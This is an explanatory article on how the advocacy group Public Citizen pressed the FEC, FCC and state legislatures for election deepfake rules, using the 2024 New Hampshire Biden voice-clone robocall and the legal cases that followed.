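# Public Citizen's use of the 2024 New Hampshire robocall to argue for election deepfake laws

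## Public Citizen's request to the Federal Election Commission in 2023

Public Citizen, a US non-profit consumer advocacy organisation, has pressed federal agencies, Congress and state legislatures since May 2023 to restrict deepfakes in election campaigns. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something that did not happen. In January 2024 a robocall in a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary, and Public Citizen cited the call in arguing for new rules. When the call went out, the group already had a request pending at the Federal Election Commission and had written a model law for the states.

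The Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2023) described itself as an independent agency that administers and enforces federal campaign finance law, with jurisdiction over the financing of campaigns for the House, the Senate, the presidency and the vice presidency. The president nominates its six commissioners and the Senate confirms them. In 2023 three were Democrats and three were Republicans. Because the commission needs four votes to act, neither party's commissioners could act without a vote from the other side. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, cable, satellite and telephone services, had no part in the 2023 petitions.

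Anyone with an interest may ask the FEC to issue, amend or repeal a rule, according to *Petitions for Rulemaking* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The petitioner must name the specific sections of the regulations at stake and give factual and legal grounds. If the petition qualifies, the commission publishes a notice and takes written comments, and it may not consider the merits until the comment period ends. The commissioners then decide whether to open a rulemaking, the formal process in which an agency proposes a binding rule, takes public comment and adopts or drops it. A petitioner therefore has to win two votes to get a rule proposed. The commissioners may weigh several grounds, and the first listed is whether they have the statutory authority.

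### The law the group wanted to use

Public Citizen asked the FEC to confirm that an existing prohibition covered deepfakes, not to create a new one. That prohibition, *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (52 U.S.C. 30124), has two parts that differ in scope.

Part (a) bars candidates for federal office, and their employees and agents, from fraudulently presenting themselves, or any organisation they control, as speaking, writing or otherwise "acting for or on behalf of" another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. It also bars them from knowingly joining a scheme to do so.

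The FEC explained what "damaging" means in the Federal Register (2002). Its example was a candidate who distributes letters containing statements harmful to an opponent and falsely attributes them to that opponent. The term also covers communications meant to suppress votes for the impersonated candidate. The commission presumes harm from the nature of the message, whether or not the impersonated candidate wins. A forged message urging an opponent's supporters to stay home would therefore count as damaging if a rival candidate or someone acting for the rival were behind it.

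Part (b) applies to everyone, but only when they pose as acting for a candidate or party to raise money. Congress added it in 2002, after years in which the FEC could do nothing about strangers who collected donations in a candidate's name. Neither part covers a person with no tie to any campaign who impersonates a candidate to hurt that candidate and doesn't ask for money.

Congress made part (a) narrower than the ban the Senate's Watergate committee had recommended. The committee wanted to ban "any individual" from posing as a candidate's representative in order to interfere with an election, but part (a) applies only to candidates and those who work for them. Two Republican commissioners, Allen Dickerson and James Trainor, quoted the recommendation in a 2021 statement that traced part (a) to the Watergate scandal. The statement is appended to Public Citizen's *Second Submission* (2023).

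### Two petitions, two votes

Public Citizen filed its first request on 16 May 2023 and, the same day, called on presidential candidates and the parties to pledge not to use deepfakes. Its *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against ‘Fraudulent Misrepresentation’ Applies* was short, and none of its examples came from an election. Robert Weissman, the group's president, and Craig Holman, its lobbyist, pointed to a fake audio clip of Biden, a fake video of the actor Morgan Freeman and a fake recording of the actress Emma Watson reading *Mein Kampf*. They worried that a "blockbuster" video released shortly before a vote might show a candidate taking a bribe or saying something offensive.

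The FEC's lawyers concluded in *REG 2023-01 (Use of AI in Campaign Ads)* that the petition met the formal requirements, and they drafted a notice inviting comments (Stevenson, Stipanovic and colleagues, 2023). On 22 June Commissioner Ellen Weintraub moved to publish the notice. The motion failed 3-3 in a ten-minute meeting, with Weintraub, Shana Broussard and the chair, Dara Lindenbaum, in favour and Dickerson, Trainor and Sean Cooksey against (FEC, *Minutes of an Open Meeting*, 2023).

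The opponents raised two objections. The first was technical but valid, because the petition cited the statute but no regulation to amend, and the procedural rules call for the specific section. The second, more fundamental objection concerned the commission's authority. According to Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023), Dickerson told the meeting that the commission could police only two frauds, an agent of one candidate pretending to be the agent of another and a fundraiser falsely claiming to act for a campaign. He added that he had supported the commission's earlier request to Congress for wider authority.

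Lindenbaum, a Democrat, said she shared his doubts about jurisdiction but voted yes because comments might give the commission or Congress useful ideas. Weintraub argued that doubt about jurisdiction was a reason to hear from commenters, since they often address that question (Gersony, 2023, *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content*). Ann Ravel, a Democratic former commissioner, said in The Hill's *How an FEC deadlock is deterring a push to regulate AI* that the FEC did have the power to clarify its rules for AI. Even so, with three Republicans opposed and the Democratic chair unconvinced, the commission was not close to having four votes for an actual rule.

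Weissman called the commission a "notoriously feckless agency" and said the failure made action by Congress and the states more urgent. Three weeks later, on 13 July, Public Citizen filed a new petition. It named the regulation, 11 C.F.R. 110.16(a), and argued at some length that the commission had the authority to act. It also added two election examples and, for the first time, exempted parody and prominently labeled deepfakes. In May the group had asked for penalties on "deliberately false AI-generated content" without mentioning either exception.

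On 10 August all six commissioners voted to take comments. Dickerson now accepted that the paperwork was in order, but Roll Call's *Effort to regulate ‘deepfake’ political ads moves forward* (2023) describes him as still unpersuaded that the commission could make such a rule. "It shouldn't matter how the fraud is accomplished," he said, listing doctored documents and airbrushed photographs as things that would already violate the statute if someone meant them to deceive. Taken literally, that is close to Public Citizen's position and hard to square with the two narrow frauds he had described in June. Dickerson, however, saw it as a reason to doubt that deepfakes needed special treatment.

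The comment period ran to 16 October. The commission received more than 2,000 comments from members of Congress, party committees, advocacy groups and individual citizens, according to the *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, which Cooksey wrote when the commission declined to open a rulemaking in September 2024. Supporters of the request included the Brennan Center for Justice and the Campaign Legal Center, two groups that work on election law. The Republican National Committee objected that the provision was not a general ban on false statements in campaigns, and it also raised First Amendment concerns.

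### How a deepfake could speak "for" an opponent

Public Citizen (2023) gave the fullest version of the legal theory in the comment it filed on 11 October. In its example, a candidate named Jones makes a deepfake of his rival, Smith, saying words that Smith never said. Public Citizen argues that Jones is then speaking "for" Smith, in the statute's sense, while hiding that he is the speaker. It considers this fraudulent because Jones intends voters to believe, falsely, that Smith said the words, and it considers the matter damaging because Jones's purpose is to hurt Smith.

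The dispute was over the meaning of the word "for". Dickerson read it as requiring the culprit to claim to represent the other campaign, while Public Citizen read it as covering speech in the other candidate's voice. Past enforcement gave some support to each reading. In a case from the 2000 election that Cooksey describes, a Republican congressional campaign mailed a letter attacking its Democratic opponent under the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats, with its own name in very small print on the back flap of the envelope. The commission found reason to believe that this broke the law. In 2014, it found no violation in a website that damaged a candidate named Aanestad, because nothing on the site suggested that Aanestad was its source. A deepfake of Smith posted on Jones's own account falls somewhere between the two cases. The voice is presented as Smith's but the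 account is plainly Jones's, and the statute does not settle which of them is the "source".

Public Citizen tried to settle the question with a 2018 policy statement by Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner, on what counts as fraudulent misrepresentation. The group called Goodman's reading fairly narrow. If deepfakes counted as fraudulent misrepresentation even under his reading, Republican commissioners would find them harder to allow. Public Citizen drew four factors from the statement.

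The first is a misrepresentation of who is speaking. Public Citizen says this "practically defines what a deepfake is", and it separates a deepfake from an ordinary distortion of an opponent's views.

The next step, on disclosure, was the hardest for Public Citizen to argue, because Goodman presumed that an accurate notice of who paid for a message defeats a claim of fraud. Public Citizen answered that if Jones prints a leaflet stating that Smith believes the sun revolves around the earth, no reader is confused about who is making the claim. But if Jones posts a deepfake of Smith saying it, viewers are still deceived even when a line names Jones as the sponsor. Only a notice that the video is fake would correct that. Goodman did allow that an explicit misrepresentation in the text can override an accurate disclaimer, so his statement gives Public Citizen's argument some support.

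The third factor is believability. A federal court had asked whether a misrepresentation was "reasonably calculated to deceive persons of ordinary prudence and comprehension", and Public Citizen thought deepfakes easily met that standard. In July it wrote that careful examination could generally still expose a fake, but by October it considered many fake images and audio clips indistinguishable from authentic ones even on close inspection, and fake video slightly less convincing.

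Finally, the group wanted the commission to presume intent to deceive. A person who forwarded a deepfake in good faith, after taking reasonable care, could rebut the presumption. This is looser than Goodman's standard, under which fraud had to be a more reasonable explanation of the facts than any alternative. Goodman was also writing mainly about part (b), which covers fundraising and was where the commission had brought most of its cases, while Public Citizen applied his analysis to part (a).

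The exemptions follow from the same reasoning. Obvious parody fools nobody, so it isn't fraud, and a prominent label removes the deception without changing the content. Public Citizen argued that the focus on fraud also answered the constitutional objection. The Supreme Court protects many political lies, partly on the theory that true speech can correct them, but it does not protect fraud. A candidate can correct a rival's false description of their views, but the target of a deepfake can only deny what voters believe they saw and heard. The FEC would have to decide only whether a campaign had faked the speaker, not whether its claims were true.

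### What the rule would have missed

Public Citizen acknowledged that a rule under part (a), which binds candidates and their agents, "will not address abuses by outside groups". Addressing those abuses would need legislation from Congress. The group still wanted the rule as "a very important first step", arguing that many of the abuses so far in the 2024 cycle had come from candidates and their agents.

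Public Citizen's own examples only partly support that. Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, complained in early 2023 that a fake news outlet on Twitter had cloned his voice to make him seem to condone police brutality. He lost, but he was not running for federal office, and the clip apparently did not come from a campaign. In Slovakia, fake audio clips spread on social media just before the national election. Citing press reports, the group suggested that the clips may have decided the election, but no American rule would have applied to them. The remaining example does fit, because the presidential campaign of Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, posted unlabeled fake images of a rival, Donald Trump, hugging Anthony Fauci, the former head of the federal infectious-disease institute. But The Hill reported that a super PAC (an outside spending group) backing DeSantis had also used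 an AI version of Trump's voice to read a post Trump had actually written. The FEC could not have acted on that under part (a), whatever it decided about deepfakes.

### The states at the end of 2023

State legislatures, by contrast, could write new prohibitions that covered anyone. Public Citizen had drafted a model state law with exceptions for clear disclosure and for obvious satire and parody, and on 20 November it launched a public tracker listing the number, text and status of each state bill on election deepfakes. Public Citizen reported that California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas and Washington had passed such laws by then, all with bipartisan support. Bills were pending in Illinois, Kentucky, New Jersey and New York.

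The number of states considering election deepfake laws was growing before the New Hampshire robocall. In December, Bloomberg Law's *More States to Push Laws Banning AI Election Deepfakes in 2024* (2023) reported that at least seven states would consider bills in the new year, and quoted Weissman on the "urgent need for state action". According to a release that Common Dreams (2024) carried on 22 January, at least a dozen further states had bills. The robocall had gone out only the day before, so it had not prompted those bills.

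## The January 2024 robocall and what Public Citizen said it showed

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice dismissed Republican attempts to draw Democrats into the primary as "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's. It then said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," although voting in the primary did not prevent anyone from voting in November.

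The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the fullest account of the calls. It fined Steve Kramer, a political consultant who claims to have worked on campaigns in 38 states. Kramer wrote the script. On 20 January Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, turned it into audio with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150. Kramer told The Washington Post that making the voice took less than 30 minutes. He sent the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, a calling firm, which placed 9,581 calls in about an hour. Kramer later put the number at 5,000.

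The calls appeared on recipients' phones to come from the household of Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Biden's name was not on the ballot because the national party had given the first primary to South Carolina. *Fake Joe Biden robocall in New Hampshire tells Democrats not to vote* (Sherman, 2024) reported that Sullivan was treasurer of a super PAC that was asking Democrats to write his name in. Kramer found her in the super PAC's FEC filings and chose her number deliberately. The recording also gave her number as the one to ring to stop further calls, so confused voters rang Sullivan during dinner. She complained to the state attorney general the next morning.

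### Kramer's explanation

Kramer said nothing in public for a month. On 23 February Carpenter told NBC News that he had made the recording for Kramer, and Kramer admitted it within days. In a statement reported in Axios' *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall*, he said, "With a mere $500 investment, anyone could replicate my intentional call." He also demanded immediate action from regulators and platforms. At his trial he testified that the call had been a New Year's resolution, prompted by worry about the lack of rules for AI in campaigns.

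The FCC's evidence is mixed on whether Kramer meant the call as a public demonstration. The morning after the calls, he texted Carpenter a link to a news story and the word "shhhhhhh". By Carpenter's account, Kramer also asked him to delete their emails and assured him that nobody could trace the call. Such secrecy would be odd if he was staging a public demonstration. But Kramer also told investigators that he had picked Sullivan for her media contacts and knew she "would blow it up", which suggests that he did want publicity for the call, though he may not have wanted to be identified.

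If Kramer was telling the truth about his motive, he staged the call to bring about regulation, which makes it weaker evidence of what campaigns would do to win votes. Either way, he showed that one person could clone a president's voice for very little money and reach thousands of voters with it.

### The prosecution, the fine and the lawsuit

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He admitted making the calls, so his defence was largely that the laws did not apply. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, so the voter suppression law did not cover it. His lawyers added that the message never named Biden and that Biden was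 not a declared candidate in the primary. On 13 June 2025 the jury acquitted him on every count. Ramer (2025) wrote in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that the jurors "apparently agreed" with these arguments, but juries do not give reasons for an acquittal, so it is impossible to tell which arguments mattered.

The federal fine was for the false phone number. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids knowingly transmitting misleading caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm, and a violation does not depend on what the caller says. The FCC checked a sample of 3,000 calls and fined Kramer $2,000 for each, or $6 million in total. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay. Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls, settled with the agency for $1 million.

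The third case was a civil suit by the League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire chapter and three voters who had received the call. Kramer never appeared, so the court treated the factual allegations against him as conceded. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found him liable on all four claims, two under the federal Voting Rights Act and Telephone Consumer Protection Act, and two under New Hampshire laws that require prerecorded political messages to identify their sponsor and forbid knowingly misrepresenting where a political call comes from. The acquittal did not prevent this, because the civil claims rested on different statutes and needed a lower standard of proof. The magistrate judge recommended an injunction against similar calls and $7,500 for each of the three voters, all of whom had realised the call was fake and voted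 anyway. Nobody objected, and the district judge's brief ruling, McAuliffe's *Order* (2025), approved the recommendations on 20 November 2025.

The League of Women Voters called the outcome a critical precedent, which is generous because it was a default judgment and nobody was arguing the other side by the end. The court also assumed, without deciding, that private parties may sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act that the League relied on.

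None of the three cases depended on a deepfake law. The two criminal charges and the statutes behind the fine and the civil judgment would have applied equally if Kramer had hired a human impressionist.

### Weissman's statements in January and May

Weissman responded on 22 January, the day after the calls and a month before anyone knew who was behind them. In Public Citizen's *New Hampshire Deepfake of Biden Shows Danger of AI in Elections*, he said "The political deepfake moment is here" and warned of "electoral chaos" if policymakers did not hurry. He accused the FEC of "slow-walking the issue", though he thought it still had time to issue rules. The agency had closed its comment period three months earlier and had not yet decided whether to begin a rulemaking. He thought Congress had to act but that it would be "foolish to bet on" it. He was more hopeful about the states, more than two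 dozen of which had a law or a bill. He said the most important thing was to establish at once "the legal and social norm that deepfake fraud will not be tolerated".

In a statement about the call, Weissman named the FEC's delay as a problem. A reader could easily have assumed that an FEC rule would have covered the call, though Weissman did not claim this. He also treated all deceptive deepfakes as one danger, although the petition concerned candidates who faked damaging statements by a rival, and this call told people not to vote. By early February, Public Citizen and the Brennan Center were citing the robocall as they pressed Congress and federal agencies for action, according to Axios' *Groups urge Congress to crack down on AI misuse in elections* (2024).

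In May, when New Hampshire announced the indictment, Weissman said in Public Citizen's *NH Deepfake Indictment Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* that the state could charge Kramer "because the robocalls aimed to deter people from voting". Almost every state forbids tricking people out of voting, he said, and New Hampshire also forbids impersonating a candidate on the phone. Most political deepfakes, however, misrepresent a candidate to voters without breaking any existing law. He said that most policymakers had "hit the snooze button" after January and that the indictment was another wake-up call.

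This argument was more careful than the one in January and relied less on the robocall. The call was a warning that people would use the technology, but it was not an example of the gap Public Citizen wanted legislators to close. The group needed cases like the DeSantis campaign's fake images of Trump to show that gap.

The gap may have been narrower than Weissman said, because existing law offered a remedy for some deepfakes. The Institute for Free Speech, a legal group that challenges restrictions on political speech, had told the FEC in January that a fake that damages a candidate's reputation may be defamation, and that candidates can already sue over it. In *REG 2023-02* (2024), the institute conceded that there was little case law on AI-generated content and that public figures must meet a high legal standard. A candidate would also be unlikely to win such a suit before election day.

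The acquittal a year later made the May statement look too confident about the other half of the argument. The law covered the calls on paper, but prosecutors could not convict a man who admitted making them. Public Citizen could have cited the verdict as evidence that existing law was too weak, but it appears to have issued no statement on it. That argument would also have been weak, because a law against deepfakes of candidates in elections would be open to the same two defences, that the primary was not a real election and that Biden was not a candidate in it.

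### The robocall in testimony to legislatures

Public Citizen used the robocall less in legislatures than its press statements suggest. On 30 January 2024, nine days after the calls, the group submitted testimony to the Hawaii legislature in support of a disclosure bill. Holman's testimony, *Public Citizen Testimony Before the Hawaiian Legislature Supporting Its Deepfake Legislation*, did not mention New Hampshire and relied on the Chicago, DeSantis and Slovakia examples that the group had already put to the FEC.

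Public Citizen (2024) cited the call in testimony to an Oregon House committee on 29 February. It described the call in two sentences, after deepfakes in Slovakia, Argentina and Turkey and before the DeSantis images. The group also recommended wording for the label that the Oregon bill would require. For audio, a speaker would have to read out a notice at the beginning and end saying that AI had generated or manipulated the recording. Kramer's message could hardly have fooled anyone with that notice attached. But a caller who spoofs someone else's number is unlikely to include the notice, so in a case like his the requirement would have served mainly as a further ground for punishment.

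Public Citizen (2025) again left out the robocall in a letter supporting a disclosure bill in Maine, though it kept the Chicago and DeSantis examples. The letter is dated 22 January 2025, but the group apparently filed it a year later. Its statement to a US Senate subcommittee for a 2025 hearing on deepfakes also omitted New Hampshire, although it warned that deepfakes had "been used to impersonate public officials".

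Four documents are too few to establish that Public Citizen had a policy of leaving the robocall out, but they do show that the group could make its case without it. Much of the Maine letter repeats the Hawaii testimony almost word for word, including a reference to the "recent" mayoral election in Chicago, which had taken place in 2023. Holman signed both and may have reused a text he had drafted before the robocall. The older examples also suited these bills better, because they showed fakes that could damage a candidate's reputation. The robocall was still part of public debate in October 2026, when an Associated Press report, published in the JC Post as *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), used it to illustrate the risk of letting campaigns make more AI-voiced calls.

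### Testing the call against the federal provision

The petition asked the FEC to apply part (a) of the federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to deepfakes. Part (a) covers only federal candidates and their employees or agents, and prohibits them from fraudulently posing as speaking for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Part (b) covers fundraising and does not apply here because Kramer asked for no money.

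The call plainly posed as Biden, using his voice and catchphrase and referring to what "we" Democrats needed. It did not give his name, but voters could recognise him without it. Gail Huntley, a 73-year-old Democrat, told Swenson and Weissert (2024), in *‘What a bunch of malarkey’*, that she knew the voice at once. She at first thought someone had taken Biden's real words out of context, but soon decided that the call was a scam because the message made no sense. The state-law defence that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary would also have been weaker under part (a), which protects candidates for federal office. Biden was running for re-election whether or not his name was on New Hampshire's ballot.

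The call would probably have met this element even on Dickerson's narrow reading, which requires the culprit to claim to represent the other campaign. Kramer completely hid his identity and made the call display a Biden supporter's number, so it was closer to the forged letterhead that the FEC had acted against after the 2000 election than to a deepfake that a candidate posts openly on his own account. The robocall therefore did little to settle the petition's hard case, deepfakes whose sponsor is obvious.

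Fraud is also easy to establish. Kramer said he wanted to warn the public, but that motive doesn't make the deception unintentional. The FCC, applying a different statute, concluded that he wanted voters to believe they were hearing from the president.

It is less certain whether the call was "damaging". In a late comment on 31 January, the Institute for Free Speech asked the FEC to reject the petition and used the robocall to argue that the word was too vague to enforce. Biden had refused to campaign in New Hampshire, and his party opposed holding the primary on that date, so the Institute questioned whether a call that had him urge people not to vote in it was damaging. "How could the Commission possibly determine this?" it asked.

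The FEC's 2002 explanation of the rule counted messages meant to suppress votes for the impersonated candidate as damaging. Biden's allies were running a write-in campaign, and Kramer had sent the call to people likely to vote for a Democrat. Biden would have lost a vote for every supporter who stayed home. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), Kramer denied suppressing turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily, but the result is irrelevant under the 2002 explanation. The Institute still had a point, since the message did not attack Biden and asked listeners to support Democrats in November. Whether the call met this element is arguable, but the better view is that it did.

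Kramer's robocall was also an awkward example for the Institute because it directly impersonated a candidate. In its comment, the Institute accepted that the vagueness problem is limited in such cases, and objected mainly to extending the rule beyond impersonation.

The call fails part (a)'s requirement that the person responsible be a candidate or act for one. The Institute did not discuss this requirement because nobody had identified the caller at the end of January. Kramer was not a candidate. He had worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the nomination, but he said his contract was to get Phillips on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. He said that the campaign "had no idea I was doing this", and the campaign denied any involvement. An agent ordinarily acts on someone else's authority, and there is no public evidence that Phillips or his staff authorised the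 call. Part (a) arguably covers anyone who is a candidate's agent for any purpose, since it refers to the person's position and not to the task. Even then, the FEC would have to show that the ballot work made Kramer an agent of Phillips, and that he still held that position in January.

On the known facts, the FEC could not have used part (a) against Kramer, even under the rule that Public Citizen wanted. That rule would have clarified what counts as impersonation, which was hardly in doubt here, but part (a) would still have covered only candidates and their agents. If Phillips's campaign had ordered the same recording, part (a) would probably have applied, with or without a new rule.

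## How the two federal commissions responded in 2024

The FCC acted first, releasing a unanimous ruling on 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the New Hampshire calls. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), applied the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main federal law on robocalls, to AI-generated voices. The Act already required callers to get consent before using "an artificial or prerecorded voice", with some exceptions, and the FCC confirmed that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words. Anyone who uses one must also state at the start of the message who is responsible for it. Such calls remained legal under the same restrictions as other prerecorded calls, as lawyers at the firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although many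 headlines called the ruling a ban.

The FCC was already considering the issue before the robocall, which may have hastened its ruling. It had asked for comments in November 2023, when it already thought that voice cloning appeared to fall under the Act. On 16 January, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general urged it to confirm this, and no commenter disagreed. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks cited the New Hampshire calls in his statement supporting the ruling. The ruling changed little for calls like Kramer's, because he had sent out a recording, and the Act covers prerecorded voices however the caller produces them.

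Weissman welcomed the ruling but said it would not solve the problem of election deepfakes. In Public Citizen's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can’t Solve the Larger Problem*, he said that the Act's prohibition "generally does not apply to non-commercial calls and non-profits". He added that the Biden calls were illegal for other reasons. The gap was narrower than he suggested, because the exemption for non-commercial callers applies to residential landlines. For mobile phones, the Act requires consent for any non-emergency call in an artificial voice, with no general exception for political callers.

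A campaign calling landlines could therefore still use a cloned voice without consent, and the ruling did not require it to disclose that the voice was AI-generated. In August, the FCC proposed transparency requirements for AI-generated calls and texts.

### The proposed notice on broadcast ads

In May 2024, Jessica Rosenworcel, who then chaired the FCC, announced a separate plan to require stations to tell their audience when a political ad contained AI-generated content. The commissioners approved the plan as a formal proposal in July, voting 3-2 along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Approves AI Political Ads NPRM on 3-2 Party Line Vote* (2024).

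The rules proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would apply to all radio and television stations. They would also apply to cable operators, satellite television providers and satellite radio companies, but only for programming under their exclusive control. Another provision dealt with companies that send programmes from an American studio to a foreign station whose signal reaches the United States.

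Under the FCC's proposal, a station selling airtime for a political ad would have to ask the buyer whether the ad contained AI-generated content. If the buyer said yes, the station would announce, just before or during the ad, that it "contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence". Television stations could instead display the statement for at least four seconds. The station would also put a notice in its online political file, the public record of requests to buy political airtime. Asking the buyer would normally be enough, though the FCC asked for views on what a station should do if a "credible third party" reported AI content that the buyer had not disclosed.

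The FCC's proposal was in some ways much broader than what Public Citizen had asked of the FEC, but it banned nothing. It applied to state as well as federal candidates, to issue ads by outside groups, and to harmless uses of AI as well as deceptive ones. The FCC proposed to define AI-generated content as an image, audio or video "generated using computational technology or other machine-based system" that depicts a person's appearance, speech or conduct, or an event. Read literally, this definition could include almost any modern advertisement.

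The FCC's proposal did not cover online ads because the agency's authority does not extend to digital and streaming platforms (JD Supra, 2024). Public Citizen's comment to the FCC cited the New Hampshire robocall, the DeSantis campaign's images of Trump, the fake Vallas audio, a super PAC's fake videos of a congressional candidate, and a deepfake of Vice President Kamala Harris that Elon Musk had posted on X. As the group described them, none of these was a television or radio ad, so the proposed notice would not have applied to them.

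Public Citizen nevertheless strongly supported the proposal. Its *FCC Proposal on AI-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* argued, as the group had to the FEC, that clear labels would largely cure the harm. Public Citizen wanted the notice at the start of the ad, since viewers might miss a later one and could not use it while watching. It also wanted a narrower definition of AI-generated content, limited to content "completely or primarily generated or significantly edited" with AI, because it feared that labels on nearly every political ad would lose their value. Meta had found that its "Made with AI" label was appearing on lightly retouched pictures and annoying users.

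Public Citizen also asked the FCC to declare formally that a required AI notice was not censorship. A federal rule forbids broadcasters to censor candidates' ads, and Public Citizen said this rule was discouraging stations from labeling ads even when they knew the ads contained deceptive deepfakes.

On 3 June Cooksey, the FEC's Republican chairman, warned Rosenworcel that the plan would intrude on the FEC's jurisdiction. Three days later Weintraub (2024), the Democratic vice chair, wrote to Rosenworcel in support of it. Weintraub argued that "no one agency currently has the jurisdiction or capacity" to deal with every aspect of AI in elections, so both commissions should make rules within their own fields.

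Brendan Carr, a Republican FCC commissioner, agreed with Cooksey. Carr's *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024) gives two main objections. The first is that Congress made the FEC the exclusive administrator of campaign finance law, including disclaimers on political ads, and gave the FCC only limited tasks, such as ensuring equal access to airtime and sponsor identification. The FCC relied mainly on its general power to make rules in the public interest. It asked commenters whether that power was sufficient, and acknowledged that it lacked this power over cable operators.

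Carr also thought that the notices would confuse people. Viewers who saw a warning on a television ad but none on the same ad online might conclude that the online version was real. Campaign lawyers would tell their clients to label everything, so viewers could no longer use the notice to identify which part of an ad was fake. Public Citizen had a similar concern about excessive labeling, which its narrower definition would have partly addressed. But redrafting could not remove the difference between television and the internet, which resulted from the limits of the FCC's authority.

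Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee tried to block the proposal and lost 14 to 12, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Political Advertising AI Comment Period Opens For FCC*. Time was a bigger obstacle, as the comment period ran until 19 September and the FCC adopted no rule before the November election. The proposal had little chance after Carr became the agency's chairman in January 2025. It appears never to have become a rule, but it is unclear whether the FCC formally withdrew it or left it pending.

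### The FEC's refusal and its interpretive rule

According to Common Dreams, Cooksey said in January 2024 that the FEC would resolve Public Citizen's petition by early summer. On 8 August he and the other two Republican commissioners put forward a draft refusal. In *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)*, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor (2024) said their most significant reason was the lack of statutory authority. They wrote that a candidate's deepfake of an opponent saying or doing something that never happened would "go well beyond the statute".

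The commission twice postponed the draft. On 10 September, Dickerson and Trainor joined two Democrats, Lindenbaum and Broussard, in proposing a different refusal, paired with an interpretive rule. An interpretive rule is an agency's published reading of existing law and creates no new binding duty.

On 19 September the commission adopted both documents, each by five votes to one (Torchinsky and Roberts, *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, 2024). Weintraub cast the only vote against the interpretive rule (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says*, 2024). She had supported the petition, so she presumably cast the vote against the refusal too. Torchinsky and Roberts, whose law firm had filed a comment questioning the FEC's authority, also mention an earlier vote of three to one with two abstentions. They treat it as the decision not to make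 a rule, but the commission needs four votes to act, so it was more likely a failed attempt to pass the Republicans' August draft.

The August draft of the FEC's refusal would have stated that the deepfakes in question lay outside the statute. The adopted version, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), does not include that finding, a difference that mattered a great deal to Public Citizen. The commission explained that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation is "technology neutral" and already applies to AI, so it would consider particular technologies case by case.

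Under the Federal Election Commission's interpretive rule, the legal question is whether someone fraudulently presents himself as acting for another candidate or party. A person can commit this fraud with AI-assisted media, forged signatures, altered documents "or any other means". The rule binds neither the commission nor the public.

The interpretive rule left open the main question in Public Citizen's petition, whether a candidate who posts a deepfake of a rival under his own name is speaking "for" the rival, so commissioners who disagreed about this could all vote for the rule.

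In their *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* (2024), Lindenbaum and Broussard were satisfied with the rule, writing that it "provides the sought-after clarity at a critical time". They called the rule a small piece of the puzzle and hoped Congress would go further. They also doubted that a "rogue actor" would obey a labeling requirement as an ordinary campaign would.

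Weissman, by then co-president of Public Citizen, had criticised the draft before the vote in the group's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*. He said it resolved "a question that was never in doubt". He was right, since even Dickerson had accepted this in 2023. But Weissman also noted that the text "at least leaves the question open", and he promised that Public Citizen would ask the FEC to find violations when suitable examples appeared. Under the August draft, such complaints would have had almost no chance of success.

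Weintraub argued that the commission had wasted its chance to issue a rule before the November election by acting too slowly, according to a statement described in The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024). Faster action alone would not have produced a rule, however, because two of the three Democrats did not support the petition.

### Whether naming the sponsor is enough

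Cooksey voted for the compromise but argued in his own ten-page statement for the position it had left out. He wrote that campaign ads that distort or even fabricate an opponent's words generally do not violate part (a) if a proper disclaimer identifies the sponsor. He considered such ads closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

Cooksey relied partly on the LaMalfa case, in which the FEC cleared the website that damaged Aanestad because it did not pose as Aanestad's own. The case supports his view that the deception must concern the source of the message, but it is less helpful on deepfakes, where the words appear to come from the target.

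The Tuchman case, over the letter on the Orange County Democrats' letterhead, is harder for him, because the FEC acted even though small print on the envelope named the real sponsor. Four commissioners from both parties, including Weintraub, explained in 2004 that they had looked for a "clear intent" to mislead recipients. So an accurate sponsor line is not a complete defence. But the letter misled voters about who had sent it, which a prominent disclaimer would have corrected. As Public Citizen had argued in 2023, naming the sponsor would not correct a deepfake in the same way.

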